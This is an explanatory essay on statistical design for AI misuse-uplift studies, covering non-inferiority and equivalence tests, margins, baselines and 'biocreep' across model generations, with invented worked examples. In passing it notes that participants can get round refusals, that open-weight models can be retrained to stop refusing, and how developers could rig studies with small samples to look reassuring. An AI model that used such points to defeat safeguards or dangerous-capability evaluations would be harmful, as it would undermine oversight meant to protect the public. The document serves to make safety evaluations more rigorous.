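# Equivalence and non-inferiority designs for testing whether an AI model gives no meaningful misuse uplift

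## Why a non-significant result does not show that uplift is absent

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much an AI model increases people's ability to do something harmful. Researchers randomly assign participants to two groups. One group may use the model, and the other has only the baseline, which is often ordinary internet access. Everyone attempts the same task, which resembles part of a real misuse, and graders score the results without knowing who had the model. Uplift is the model group's average score (or success rate) minus the baseline group's. Assignment is random so that prior skill isn't mistaken for help from the model. If participants chose their own group, the more skilled ones might all choose the model.

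Two early studies, one by the RAND Corporation and the other OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), found no statistically significant difference between people who had a chatbot and people who had only the internet. Walsh (2024), discussing both in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, pointed out that the same differences in score could have been significant with many more participants. A small invented example shows why this objection applies to any study of this kind.

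### A worked example with 40 people

Suppose 40 people take part, 20 in each group. Two succeed with the internet alone (10%) and four succeed with the model (20%), so the observed uplift is 10 percentage points.

The usual analysis is a superiority test. Its null hypothesis, the statement researchers use the data to try to reject, is that the model makes no difference. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. Here, six people succeeded, four in one group and two in the other. If the model made no difference, those six would have succeeded in either group, and only random assignment determined which group each was in. Chance alone would split six people at least as unevenly as four to two about 66% of the time, so p = 0.66. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when p is below 0.05, so this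 result is far from significant.

A non-significant result does not justify the conclusion that "the model gives no uplift". The p-value is calculated by assuming that the model makes no difference, so it cannot support that assumption. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) explains that a large p-value is only an absence of evidence against the null hypothesis.

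A confidence interval tells the reader more. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value about 95% of the time if researchers repeated the experiment over and over. Loosely, it is the range of uplifts that the data do not rule out. For a difference between two success rates the textbook formula is the observed difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors:

$$0.20 - 0.10 \;\pm\; 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.20 \times 0.80}{20} + \frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{20}} \;=\; 0.10 \pm 0.22$$

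The interval runs from −12 to +32 percentage points. (The formula is crude for counts this small, but more careful methods move the ends by only a point or so.) At the low end, the model makes people less likely to succeed. At the high end, it raises the success rate from about one person in ten to about four in ten, which would be alarming on almost any view of the task. The interval also includes zero, and a study of forty people is too small to distinguish between these possibilities.

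A false positive is a finding of uplift where none exists, and a false negative is a failure to find uplift that does exist. Power is the probability that a test will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. The 0.05 threshold limits false positives to one in twenty but does not limit false negatives, whose rate depends on how many people take part and how much their scores vary. In the example, with two successes at the baseline, the model group would have needed nine successes for an exact test to give a significant result. Eight successes against two, a fourfold difference, gives p = 0.065, which a paper could report as "no significant uplift".

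Standard statistical methods are an odd fit for testing dangerous capability. As OpenAI noted about its own study, they aim to minimise false positives, but false negatives may be much worse when evaluating the risk from a model.

### The same mistake in medicine

Doctors made this mistake long before anyone ran an uplift study. In a classic note, *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, the medical statisticians Altman and Bland (1995) objected to calling a clinical trial "negative" when it had found no significant difference, because the word implies that the trial had shown there was no difference. Usually the trial was just too small to tell. They cited a review of 71 such trials from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, of which only 30% were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference in effectiveness.

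One of their cases is close to the 40-person example. A trial compared a drug with an injection procedure for patients bleeding from swollen veins. It enrolled 100 patients, although the investigators' calculation had suggested that they needed 1,800. If the treatments had differed by the amount the investigators considered worthwhile, the trial would have had a 5% chance of a significant result. A test at the 5% level has the same chance when there is no difference, so the p-value gave almost no information about whether the treatments differed by that amount. The investigators still concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although the confidence interval allowed for a gap of up to 20 percentage points in cure rates.

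Altman and Bland also showed that running more trials does not solve the problem if readers only count how many were significant. Of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack, only five had found a significant effect, but pooling all 24 showed a 22% reduction in deaths. The non-significant results had delayed recognition that the treatment worked. Many small uplift studies that each find no significant effect could mislead readers in the same way.

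The note is also unusual in treating hazards separately from treatments. The two statisticians thought it was usually reasonable to withhold a new treatment until there is positive evidence for it. Where public health is at stake, as with pesticide residues in drinking water, they doubted that a lack of evidence was a good enough reason to do nothing. The same doubt applies to an AI model that might help people do serious harm.

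Despite this warning, around half of scientific papers still present non-significant results as showing no effect, Halsey (2025) reports in *Saying 'no' with confidence*. Halsey suspects that few students hear of the alternatives.

### Reversing the null hypothesis

The alternative that matters most here keeps the machinery of testing and changes what the data have to reject. Before the study begins, someone fixes a margin, the smallest uplift that would matter. The reversed null hypothesis is that the model's uplift is at least as large as the margin. Writing *U* for the true uplift and *M* for the margin:

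- reversed null hypothesis: *U* ≥ *M*
- alternative: *U* < *M*

A study supports a claim of "no meaningful uplift" only if the data reject the reversed null hypothesis that uplift is at least as large as the margin. In practice, researchers check whether the upper confidence bound, the largest uplift still compatible with the data, falls below the margin.

Suppose the margin is 20 points. In the 40-person study the upper bound is 32, so the researchers cannot reject the reversed null hypothesis and may not claim that uplift is below the margin. They have not shown that the model is dangerous either. They have learned very little, and this design requires them to report that. Even an observed difference of zero might not be enough to support the claim. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), the American drug regulator's guidance on such trials, gives an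 example in which two drugs perform identically on average and the trial still fails, because the interval around zero is wide enough to cross the margin.

If the study had 400 people and the same success rates, 10% and 20%, the interval would shrink to between +3 and +17 points. Both test results would change. The superiority test would show significant uplift, and the reversed test would show that uplift is below 20 points. These results are consistent because the model helps, but by less than the amount chosen in advance as meaningful. The tests don't establish whether 20 points was a good threshold, which is hard to judge.

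The reversal mainly changes who benefits from a weak study. The table gives the chance of each result at different group sizes, for a task with a 10% baseline success rate. In the two middle columns, the model's true uplift is 20 percentage points, exactly the margin, so a reassuring result is a mistake. In the last column, the true uplift is zero.

| People in each group | True uplift 20 points: superiority test finds no significant uplift | True uplift 20 points: reversed test puts uplift below the margin | True uplift zero: reversed test puts uplift below the margin |
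|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 63% | 2.5% | 56% |
| 50 | 27% | 2.5% | 92% |
| 100 | 5% | 2.5% | over 99% |

(The figures use the same rough approximation as the interval above; an exact superiority test with 20 people per group would miss the uplift more often still.)

A developer who wants a reassuring result from the superiority test does best with few participants. With 20 per group, the study will miss a rise in the success rate from 10% to 30% more than half the time. Noisy scoring has the same effect because it widens the confidence interval and makes zero harder to exclude. Under the reversed test, the chance of false reassurance stays at about 2.5% regardless of sample size. A developer whose model is harmless also has a reason to recruit more people, because a small study may well fail to show that the model is harmless.

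### Where the reversed design comes from

The design grew out of the approval of generic drugs. A company that wants to sell a copy of an existing medicine has to show that the body absorbs the copy about as well as the original. Pharmacologists call this property bioavailability and estimate it from blood concentrations. For years many analysts tested the hypothesis of no difference and treated a non-significant result as a pass. Most of them knew that a weak study could pass this way, so they also required the study to have an estimated power of at least 80% to detect a difference large enough to matter.

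In *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, the FDA statistician Schuirmann (1987) showed that requiring adequate power does not make a non-significant difference reliable evidence that two products are equivalent. In one example, differences of up to 20 units are acceptable. If a study observes a difference of 10 units with a standard error of 6, the difference is not significant, the estimated power is adequate, and the products pass. If a more precise study observes the same difference with a standard error of 2, the difference is significant and the products fail, even though this study gives much stronger evidence that the true difference is under 20. The maximum rate at which the method wrongly passed non-equivalent products also rose with the size of the study and approached 20%, although many users believed it was at most 5%.

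An uplift study that reports a non-significant difference and 80% power to detect a worrying one uses the method that Schuirmann criticized.

His replacement, the two one-sided tests procedure (TOST), takes as its null hypothesis that the products differ by an unacceptable amount in either direction. He credited the statisticians Hauck and Anderson with a clear account of why "no difference" is the wrong null hypothesis for this purpose. He also cautioned that failing to reject the hypothesis of an unacceptable difference does not show that the difference is unacceptable, since a further study of the same products might show that it is acceptable.

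Clinical researchers use a one-sided version of this procedure, the non-inferiority trial, when they only need to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one. They usually do this because giving half the patients a placebo would be unethical when a serious disease already has an effective treatment. Instead, they compare the new drug with the established one and try to rule out a loss of benefit larger than the margin. The test is one-sided because the new drug is allowed to be better.

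The question about uplift is also one-sided, but in the opposite direction. The "inferior" outcome is more capability for harm, and a model that made people worse at the task would not be a concern. FDA wrote its guidance for showing that drugs work, and it expressly gives no recommendations on using these designs to assess a drug's safety. Uplift studies can therefore borrow the logic of these designs, but not the conventions about margins that drug regulators have developed.

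Schumi and Wittes (2011) warn in *Through the looking glass* that non-inferiority trials tend to reward careless investigators. They imagine a trial whose randomisation fails so badly that half the patients in each group are on the old treatment and half are on the new one. The groups will look alike whatever the drugs do, so the trial will very probably "demonstrate" non-inferiority. The same could happen in an uplift study if half the baseline group used a chatbot at home without telling the researchers. Reversing the null hypothesis makes a study less likely to show non-inferiority when error widens the confidence interval, but it does not protect against error that shrinks the difference itself.

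### The questions a designer has to answer

Researchers who want to show that a model gives no meaningful uplift therefore have several decisions to make before recruiting participants. The baseline comes first because the margin is measured from it, and the margin comes before the sample size because the sample size calculation requires it.

1. **Compared with what?** The internet alone, the internet plus older AI models, and the help of a human expert are different baselines, and one model can show large uplift over the first and none over the last.
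2. **How much is too much?** The margin has to come from people who understand the harm. Schuirmann assigned the equivalent choice to experts in medicine and drug science, and pointedly not to the statistician.
3. **Which test?** A non-inferiority test asks only whether uplift could be too large. An equivalence test also asks whether the model could make people markedly worse.
4. **How many people?** Enough that, if the model is in fact harmless, the upper confidence bound will probably fall below the margin.
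5. **What could hide an effect?** Participants may not know how to get useful answers from the model, the model may refuse to help in ways that a determined user would get round, or the task may be so hard that everyone fails it. A study has assay sensitivity if it could have detected uplift the size of the margin had there been any. American drug regulations have since 1985 told investigators who claim that two drugs are similar to assess whether their study could have detected a difference.

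## Choosing the comparison and stating the hypothesis to be rejected

The claim "this model gives no meaningful misuse uplift" is too vague to test, partly because "uplift" has no settled meaning. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), RAND researchers use the word for any gain in human performance from access to AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute uses it for help to people who intend harm, and OpenAI has used it for changes in performance between versions of a model.

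The same guidelines offer a template for a well-scoped claim. A researcher fills in the people and the task, the kind of AI access, the outcome, the estimated change with its confidence interval, what the comparison group had, and the period of the study. If a claim won't fit the template, its author has probably concluded too much. A claim of no meaningful uplift needs the same parts and a margin. Here is an invented one:

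> Access to the 1 March version of Model X with its refusals removed raises the share of participants who reach the pass mark by less than 10 percentage points, compared with access to the internet without AI tools. Participants have a science degree but no laboratory experience, and they have ten hours for a written planning task.

Changing almost any part of this could change the answer.

**People.** Participants should resemble the people whose misuse is in question, and developers worry about more than one group. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), an industry body's survey of safety policies, gives the examples of people with low or moderate skill who want to make a known chemical weapon and highly skilled people who want to make a new biological one. An upper bound on uplift for the first group does not apply to the second. Partly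 for this reason, OpenAI recruited students and biologists with PhDs as separate populations.

A result from a one-hour session would not cover someone who can spend a week on the problem. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices up to 13 hours on the most involved tasks in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. It's unclear whether more time would increase or decrease the measured uplift, since people with only the internet may catch up.

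**Model version.** The 2026 guidelines advise researchers to pin the model version, because a developer can update a model mid-study. Zhang and colleagues let participants use several models at once, and added Claude Opus 4 when it came out halfway through data collection. Only 11% of participants used it, and the researchers report that it had no significant impact on the results, though that claim also needs a margin. This design suits a study of what current AI as a whole adds, but it can't support a claim about any single model. A claim about one version also goes out of date as the model changes. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends retesting the affected components after any material change in a model's training, tools or release method.

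### Safeguards on or off

Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. A claim that uplift is below the margin is stronger when it is about a model with its safeguards off. Refusals only take help away, so the bound should also hold with safeguards on. A result with safeguards on doesn't establish a bound for the model without them, because it depends on how good the participants were at getting round them, and someone more practised might do better. In the study by Zhang and colleagues the safeguards were on, and 89.6% of participants still reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted.

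Whether a developer should test the model with safeguards on or off depends on the decision the study will inform. According to the Frontier Model Forum, most companies' safety policies use two thresholds in sequence. The first is whether the model could enable extreme harm if the company released it without further safeguards, so the study should have safeguards off. The second is whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough for release, so the study should have safeguards on and participants who try hard to defeat them. For an open-weight model, only the safeguards-off claim is worth much, because anyone can download the parameters and retrain the model to stop refusing.

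### The hypotheses in symbols

Let $p_A$ be the probability that a person from the stated population succeeds with the model, and $p_B$ the probability that such a person succeeds with only the baseline. Uplift is $U = p_A - p_B$. With δ, the letter statisticians most often use, for the margin *M* of the earlier example, the hypotheses are:

$$H_0: p_A - p_B \ge \delta \qquad\qquad H_1: p_A - p_B < \delta$$

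In the invented claim, δ is 10 percentage points. If graders award scores instead of a pass or fail, average scores replace the probabilities.

The margin can also be a ratio, which makes the null hypothesis $p_A / p_B \ge \rho$ for some number ρ above 1. The choice between a ratio and a difference matters when success is rare. A rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 20% to 40% are both doublings, but the second adds twenty times as many successes. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that companies state increases in risk in absolute terms for this reason. Its example is that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill many more people than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks, because heart attacks kill far more people to begin with.

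Researchers who borrow a non-inferiority test from elsewhere usually have to reverse the inequality, because in most of these tests a high score is good. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026), for example, compares a candidate prediction model with a reference model, and the candidate passes if the lower confidence bound on the difference in performance is above minus the margin. Applied unchanged to uplift data, that test would check whether the AI model makes people worse at the task by more than the margin, so a model that gave enormous uplift would pass easily.

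### When a lower limit helps

A misuse claim usually needs only the upper limit, because a model that makes people worse at the task adds no danger. A large negative result can still be a warning about the study. Suppose each group has 100 people, and 30% succeed with the internet alone but only 12% succeed with the internet and the model. The observed uplift is −18 points, with a 95% interval from −29 to −7. The upper bound is below any positive margin, so the study rejects the reversed null hypothesis. But people in the model group also had the internet and could have ignored the model. Their lower success rate may mean that they lost hours to refusals or believed wrong answers that a practised user would have caught, or that the graders mixed up the groups. None of these explanations gives much reason to think that the model would be of little help to a determined person.

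One response is to add a lower limit, −λ, and test for equivalence:

$$H_0: U \ge \delta \;\text{ or }\; U \le -\lambda \qquad\qquad H_1: -\lambda < U < \delta$$

The two limits need not be the same distance from zero, because the upper one is based on a judgement about harm and the lower one on a judgement about how badly a competent user of the model could plausibly do. If the test fails to reject the null hypothesis only because of the lower limit, the result is no cause for alarm about the model, but researchers should look for what went wrong in the study before they claim anything reassuring.

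*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of automated decision models, gives the usual error rates as 2.5% for a one-sided non-inferiority test and 5% for each of the two tests in an equivalence procedure. A team that switched from non-inferiority to equivalence and followed these conventions would therefore double its tolerated risk of wrongly concluding that a model gives no meaningful uplift. It can avoid this by keeping the upper test, which checks whether uplift is below the margin, at 2.5%.

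### Internet only, or internet plus older models

The baseline has as much influence on the answer as the model does. Suppose the true success rates on some task are as follows (all the figures are invented):

| Who attempts the task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Novices with the internet only | 10% |
| Novices with the internet and older AI models | 25% |
| Novices with the internet and the new model | 30% |
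| Novices with the internet and an expert tutor | 35% |
| Experts with the internet only | 70% |

The new model's uplift is 20 points compared with the internet alone, but 5 points compared with the internet plus older models, because the second baseline already includes the 15 points that older models contribute. If δ is 10 points, a large study would support a claim of no meaningful uplift against the second baseline and contradict it against the first.

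The internet-only comparison measures what the model adds to a world without modern AI. Any claim about uplift needs at least a baseline of this kind. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) fault an early exercise in which three small groups of students without scientific training used chatbots to look into planning a biological attack. The researchers concluded that chatbots would make dangerous agents widely accessible, but no group had tried the same thing with the internet alone, so nobody could tell what the chatbots had added. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) also defines the baseline as the risk without language models, but estimates it without an experiment, largely from historical frequencies and incident reports, before adding the models' contribution.

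Anything researchers give to both groups also becomes part of the baseline. For one design task, Zhang and colleagues gave participants the published paper the task was based on. They acknowledge that this probably reduced the possible uplift, since a model might help people find the right paper.

The comparison with older models measures what one more release would add to what people can already get, which many safety policies call "marginal risk." The argument for this comparison is that an open model adds minimal net risk if it only reproduces capabilities that are cheap and accessible elsewhere, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* puts it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) grants that the comparison can be valuable when a company is deciding about a particular release, but warns against relying on it alone.

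The argument depends on attackers being able to use the older model about as well as participants in the study can. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) list conditions for this in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, and they think the conditions may well fail. Malicious users must know that the riskier model exists and be able to switch to it easily, and the two models must not be more useful together than apart. An experiment can hide failures of the first two conditions. If researchers give the baseline group an older model, and perhaps a lesson in using it, participants don't have to find it or switch to it themselves. The baseline group then does better than real attackers would without the new model, so the measured uplift is too small.

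A comparison with older models also needs to specify which models, and with what safeguards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that it is often unclear whether a baseline includes current AI systems and, if it does, whether it includes the company's own or only its competitors'. Company policies in 2025 differed on this. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessments before safeguards, while Microsoft compared a model with currently available tools, including open-weight models. Amazon's threshold was material uplift beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search", which Williams and colleagues think may or may not include other companies' models. On the invented figures, the uplift would be 20 points under one reading and 5 under the other. Meta counted a model as critical only if a threat scenario would not occur without that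 particular model. On a literal reading, if two companies released equally dangerous models, neither model would count as critical, because the scenario could occur with the other.

A comparison with an older model is also hard to interpret if nobody has measured that model's own uplift. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, a guide for medical researchers, explains that these designs assume a well-established standard for comparison, and that showing two unproven therapies to be equivalent usually teaches very little. Similarly, finding that a new model gives little uplift over an older one is reassuring only if independent evidence shows that the older one gives little uplift over the internet.

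A study with three groups avoids having to choose a single comparison. One group has the internet, the second also has older models, and the third also has the new model. According to Schumi and Wittes, Europe's medicines regulator similarly suggests that non-inferiority trials include a placebo group beside the established treatment wherever possible. The ethical objection to placebos doesn't apply here, since nobody is harmed by attempting a research task without a chatbot. However, the third group costs money, and each comparison needs its own null hypothesis and margin.

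### Experts as the benchmark

When the comparison is with human experts, the reassuring result is a difference. If novices with the model performed about as well as experts, that would be alarming, so the safe claim is that they still fall short of experts by more than some stated gap, γ. Writing $p_E$ for the success rate of experts without AI:

$$H_0: p_E - p_A \le \gamma \qquad\qquad H_1: p_E - p_A > \gamma$$

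The null hypothesis includes every case in which assisted novices come close to experts, match them or beat them, as they did on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores in the study by Zhang and colleagues. Researchers reject it if the lower confidence bound on the gap is above γ.

Suppose the rates with the new model are 70% for experts and 30% for novices (both invented), and γ is 20 points. In a study with 20 experts and 40 novices, the observed gap is 40 points, with a 95% interval from 15 to 65. The experts did significantly better by the ordinary test, but the true gap could be as small as 15 points, which is less than γ, so the researchers may not make the safe claim. With 50 experts and 100 novices, they may make it, because the interval runs from 24 to 56 and is entirely above γ.

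This test measures how capable assisted novices are, not how much the model contributed. A model that raised novices' success rate from 5% to 40% could pass because they would still be 30 points below these experts, even though they had become eight times as likely to succeed. On an easy task where 65% of novices succeed with the internet alone, a model can't pass even if it is useless. To claim that a model neither adds much nor brings novices near expert level, a developer has to reject two null hypotheses, one comparing assisted novices with the internet-only group and one comparing them with the experts.

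The expert comparison is also weaker evidence than the others because researchers can't randomly assign expertise. The gap depends on which experts they recruit and the conditions they set. Zhang and colleagues allowed their experts 15 to 30 minutes for each question and any resources except language models and colleagues. Tight limits on experts narrow the gap and make a reassuring result harder to get, which errs towards caution. A developer could widen the gap by recruiting outstanding specialists and giving them unlimited time. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call for much more rigour and transparency about human baselines across AI evaluation. Both are needed when a safety claim rests on a gap below experts.

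The experts should work without AI. According to the 2026 guidelines, many capability thresholds refer to expert-level work without specifying whether the expert has AI help. If the model raised the experts in the example from 70% to 95%, the gap between them and assisted novices would widen by 25 points, and the model would look safer because it had helped the experts.

Experts can also serve as tutors in a study. In that design, only novices attempt the task, and researchers randomly assign them to get help from either the model or a human expert. The comparison shows whether the model can replace the knowledgeable accomplice a malicious person would otherwise have to recruit. In the table, the tutor raises novices' success rate from 10% to 35% and the model raises it to 30%, so the model provides four-fifths of the tutor's uplift. Novices with the model still have a success rate 40 percentage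 points below that of experts who do the task themselves. A study that compared only assisted novices with experts could therefore correctly find a large gap but miss that the model helps novices nearly as much as an expert tutor does.

If the comparison is with an expert tutor, the reassuring claim would again be a shortfall, meaning that novices with the tutor outperform novices with the model by more than a stated gap. A finding of "no meaningful uplift over a tutor" would not be reassuring, because few people who intend serious harm have an expert tutor, and a model that matches one would give them help they lacked.

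### Drift from one model to the next

Comparing each model with its predecessor creates a problem that no single study reveals. Suppose a company allows each new model to raise the success rate by up to 1.3 times over the model before, and every release comes as close to the limit as it can:

| Generation | Highest success rate allowed | Multiple of the internet-only rate |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 10% | 1 |
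| First model | 13% | 1.3 |
| Second model | 17% | 1.7 |
| Third model | 22% | 2.2 |
| Fourth model | 29% | 2.9 |
| Fifth model | 37% | 3.7 |

The last figure is $1.3^5 \approx 3.71$, so five studies could each correctly report an increase below 1.3-fold while the success rate almost quadrupled. Margins in percentage points also accumulate, but by addition, so five increases of 3 points total 15 points.

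The table shows the drift that the rule permits, and actual drift would probably be slower. A model with a true increase of exactly 1.3-fold would pass only about 2.5% of the time, so five such models in a row are very unlikely to pass. But a large study would nearly always pass a model with a 1.15-fold increase, which is well inside the limit, and five such increases in a row would double the success rate.

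Medical researchers call the same problem "biocreep". *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) describes how a slightly inferior treatment passes a non-inferiority trial and becomes the comparison for the next one, so that the benefit wears away over successive trials. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, raises the concern about coronary stents and implantable valves when manufacturers test each generation only against earlier ones. Many trials comparing such devices allowed relative margins above 1.5. Drug regulators try to limit the loss by asking that a new treatment preserve a share of the old one's effect, typically at least half, but two successive replacements that each preserve only half would leave a quarter of the original effect. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against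 Degradation*, an observational study of registered and published trials, concluded that the choice of margin did not, on average, prevent the decline.

Writers on AI policy have raised the same worry without the statistics. The Frontier Model Forum calls it "risk creep", and Williams and colleagues compare it to a frog in slowly heating water. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes how each model may look like a safe increment while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. Open-weight releases make this worse, because a company can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* therefore rejects justifying each open-weight release by comparing it with the previous one.

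The remedy is to keep the baseline fixed. The company tests each new model against the same null hypothesis, that its uplift over the internet without AI is at least δ, so any uplift from earlier models counts toward the same limit. *A victim of its own progress* recommends the equivalent for trials of migraine drugs, which is to tie the margin at least partly to the original placebo-controlled data. A company could instead compare each model with its predecessor and shrink the margin. But to keep the total uplift over five generations within 1.3-fold, it could allow each generation only about 1.05-fold. Establishing that would take very large studies, and the company would have to know the number of generations in advance.

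A fixed baseline also has drawbacks. The Frontier Model Forum warns that such a baseline could handicap a careful company whose competitors proceed with weaker safeguards, and that threats change over time for reasons unrelated to AI. The baseline is also becoming hard to reproduce, because search engines now include AI answers and websites carry AI-written text. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) cautions that people in an internet-only group may therefore get AI help without looking for it. Zhang and colleagues had their comparison group use a search setting that leaves out Google's AI summaries, but this setting doesn't remove AI-written pages from the results.

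Researchers might try to avoid the difficulty by reusing an internet-only group from 2023, but they would then have to assume that similar people would perform the same way on the same task today. Drug trials that rely on old placebo data need a comparable "constancy assumption". *The ABC of non-inferiority margin setting* (Julious, 2011) lists this assumption among the three things to consider when analysing such a trial, and *Equivalence and non inferiority trials* (D'Agostino, 2011) reports that inconsistency with the earlier trials is a common problem. Including a new internet-only group in every study is safer, even if the internet it uses differs somewhat from that of 2023.

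A fixed baseline may eventually stop distinguishing between releases. Once the uplift from widely available models exceeds δ, every comparable later model will fail the test, including one that adds nothing to what people already have. A company may then have a good case that withholding its model would make little difference, and a comparison with older models is the right evidence for that case. The company would still be wrong to say that the model gives no meaningful uplift.

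## Setting and justifying the margin

How reassuring a passing result is depends on the margin δ. The 400-person study in the first section had an upper bound of 17 percentage points, so it passes if δ is 20 points and fails if δ is 10. The data can't determine which margin is right. The European drug regulator, EMA, tells companies in its *Guideline on the choice of the non-inferiority margin* to justify each margin on both clinical and statistical grounds, and offers no rule that covers every case. In November 2025, EMA released a draft replacement for consultation, the *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials*.

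Uplift studies have no agreed method for setting the margin. A team could work back from the harm it wants to prevent, ask experts, look at how much people in the baseline group differ from one another, or take a fraction of the gap between novices and experts. These methods give very different margins for the same task. The examples below use the invented figures from the previous section's table, in which 10% of novices and 70% of experts succeed with only the internet.

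### Working back from harm

Suppose people attempt a certain kind of attack N times a year, and society would tolerate at most T extra successes a year because of the model. If the model raises each attempt's chance of success by U, it adds N × U successes a year. The largest tolerable uplift is therefore

$$\delta = \frac{T}{N}$$

If there are 20 attempts a year and the tolerance is one extra success in 20 years (both figures are invented), T is 0.05 extra successes a year and δ is 0.05/20 = 0.0025, or a quarter of a percentage point. No uplift study of realistic size could test a margin that small.

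This is the only method that starts from what people worry about, and it makes disagreements explicit. Someone who thinks that 10 points is acceptable has to argue for fewer attempts or a higher tolerance. But the inputs are mostly guesses. If there are two attempts a year instead of 20, δ is 2.5 points. Historical records help a little. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty et al., 2026), an Amazon-led study of uplift in planning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, cites a database of 387 chemical and 89 biological plots in which someone apparently meant to release an agent. Such a database can't include undiscovered plots. T is a political judgement about how much extra risk people should bear in return for the model's benefits.

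The formula also assumes that the number of attempts is fixed. Suppose 1% of attempts succeed with or without the model, but the model encourages more people to try, and attempts rise from 20 to 40 a year. Uplift is zero, but expected successes rise from 0.2 to 0.4 a year. That is one extra success every five years, which is four times the tolerance. An uplift study would miss this increase because researchers recruit the participants and tell them to attempt the task.

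The largest uncertainty is probably the step from the study's task to a real attack. Participants write a plan or do a laboratory exercise, and OpenAI stressed that information alone isn't enough to create a biological threat. Let c be the chance that someone who passes the task could carry out the attack, and assume that someone who fails it could not. The margin on the task is then

$$\delta_{\text{task}} = \frac{T}{N \times c}$$

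If c is one in 20, the margin grows from 0.25 points to 5. A developer can therefore get a wide margin just by arguing that the practical obstacles are severe. They may well be, but there is little evidence about c because the experiment needed to measure it would be unethical.

### Asking experts

A team can instead ask people who know the threat how much uplift would change their advice. The question should name a decision, such as whether to release the model without further safeguards, because experts may understand "meaningful" in different ways. The experts should answer separately before they confer, and the team should decide beforehand how to combine their answers. If five experts answer 2, 5, 5, 10 and 25 points, the median is 5 and the mean is 9.4, so using the mean would nearly double the margin, mostly because of one lenient expert.

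Such judgements may be unreliable. Luca Righetti, writing for the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes a laboratory trial with 153 novices that he helped to run. The result surprised most of the biology experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) who had made predictions, and several lowered their estimates of the risk. Predicting how much a model will help is a different task from judging how much help would matter, but both depend on knowing what novices can do without AI. Righetti says people had disagreed widely about that baseline. An expert who gets it wrong will also misjudge what a five-point rise would mean.

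It would be more useful to ask forecasters how many extra attacks they would expect each year if uplift were 5, 10 or 20 points. The team would then find the uplift whose forecast matches the harm it tolerates. This replaces separate guesses about N and c with a single conditional forecast, but successful attacks are so rare that nobody could check the forecasters' accuracy soon enough to be useful.

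Experts may also disagree because they care about different things. Campbell and Gustafson (2020), in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*, describe a trial that compared bevacizumab, a cheap treatment for an eye disease, with the far more expensive ranibizumab. The investigators chose a margin of five letters, which some observers called generous before anyone had seen the results. Many doctors were already giving patients the cheap drug without waiting for the trial, so no margin would have satisfied both groups.

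### Using the spread within the baseline group

European assessors of genetically modified crops base their equivalence limits on the natural variation among ordinary commercial varieties. Companies grow several of these varieties beside the modified crop in field trials and measure the same nutrients and other compounds in all of them.

For an uplift study, the counterpart would be several internet-only groups from different places. Suppose five universities each supply 100 novices, of whom 6, 9, 10, 12 and 15 succeed. The standard deviation of the five success rates is 3.4 percentage points. A developer might propose that as δ, arguing that a model with a smaller effect matters less than the choice of university.

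Most of that spread is noise, because chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3.1 points with groups of 100 even if the universities were identical. Removing the noise leaves a standard deviation of about 1.4 points (the square root of 3.4² − 3.1²) for the real variation. A team that skipped this correction and recruited only 20 people per university could expect a spread of nearly 7 points from chance alone. Its worse study would give it a wider margin, which brings back the incentive to run weak studies that the reversed null hypothesis removes.

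A more serious problem with the analogy is that variation among novices has no record of safety. People have eaten the existing crop varieties for years, so experience has shown that the range among them is safe. A model may also raise everybody's score, rather than move one person within the existing range. Suppose novices' scores follow a bell curve and only the top 1% score high enough to be dangerous. If a model raises every score by one standard deviation, which is an ordinary difference between two novices, about 9% will score that high. Even an increase of a fifth of a standard deviation would bring the dangerous share to 1.7%.

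### Taking a fraction of the gap to experts

In non-inferiority drug trials, M1 is the established drug's effect over placebo. A new drug that lost all of M1 would be no better than placebo, so M1 is a natural upper limit for the margin. Investigators then decide how much of the effect the new drug has to keep, which YHEC (2021), a health-economics consultancy, calls the "preserved fraction". If the established drug prevents 12 deaths per thousand patients and the new one must keep half of that effect, the margin is six deaths per thousand.

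The same approach can use the distance between novices with the internet only and experts. If f is the share of that distance that a model may close,

$$\delta = f \times (p_E - p_B)$$

If experts score 70% and novices score 10%, the gap is 60 points, and an f of one-tenth gives a margin of 6 points. The result is easy to explain ("less than a tenth of the way to an expert"), and the same f works for any task or scoring scale.

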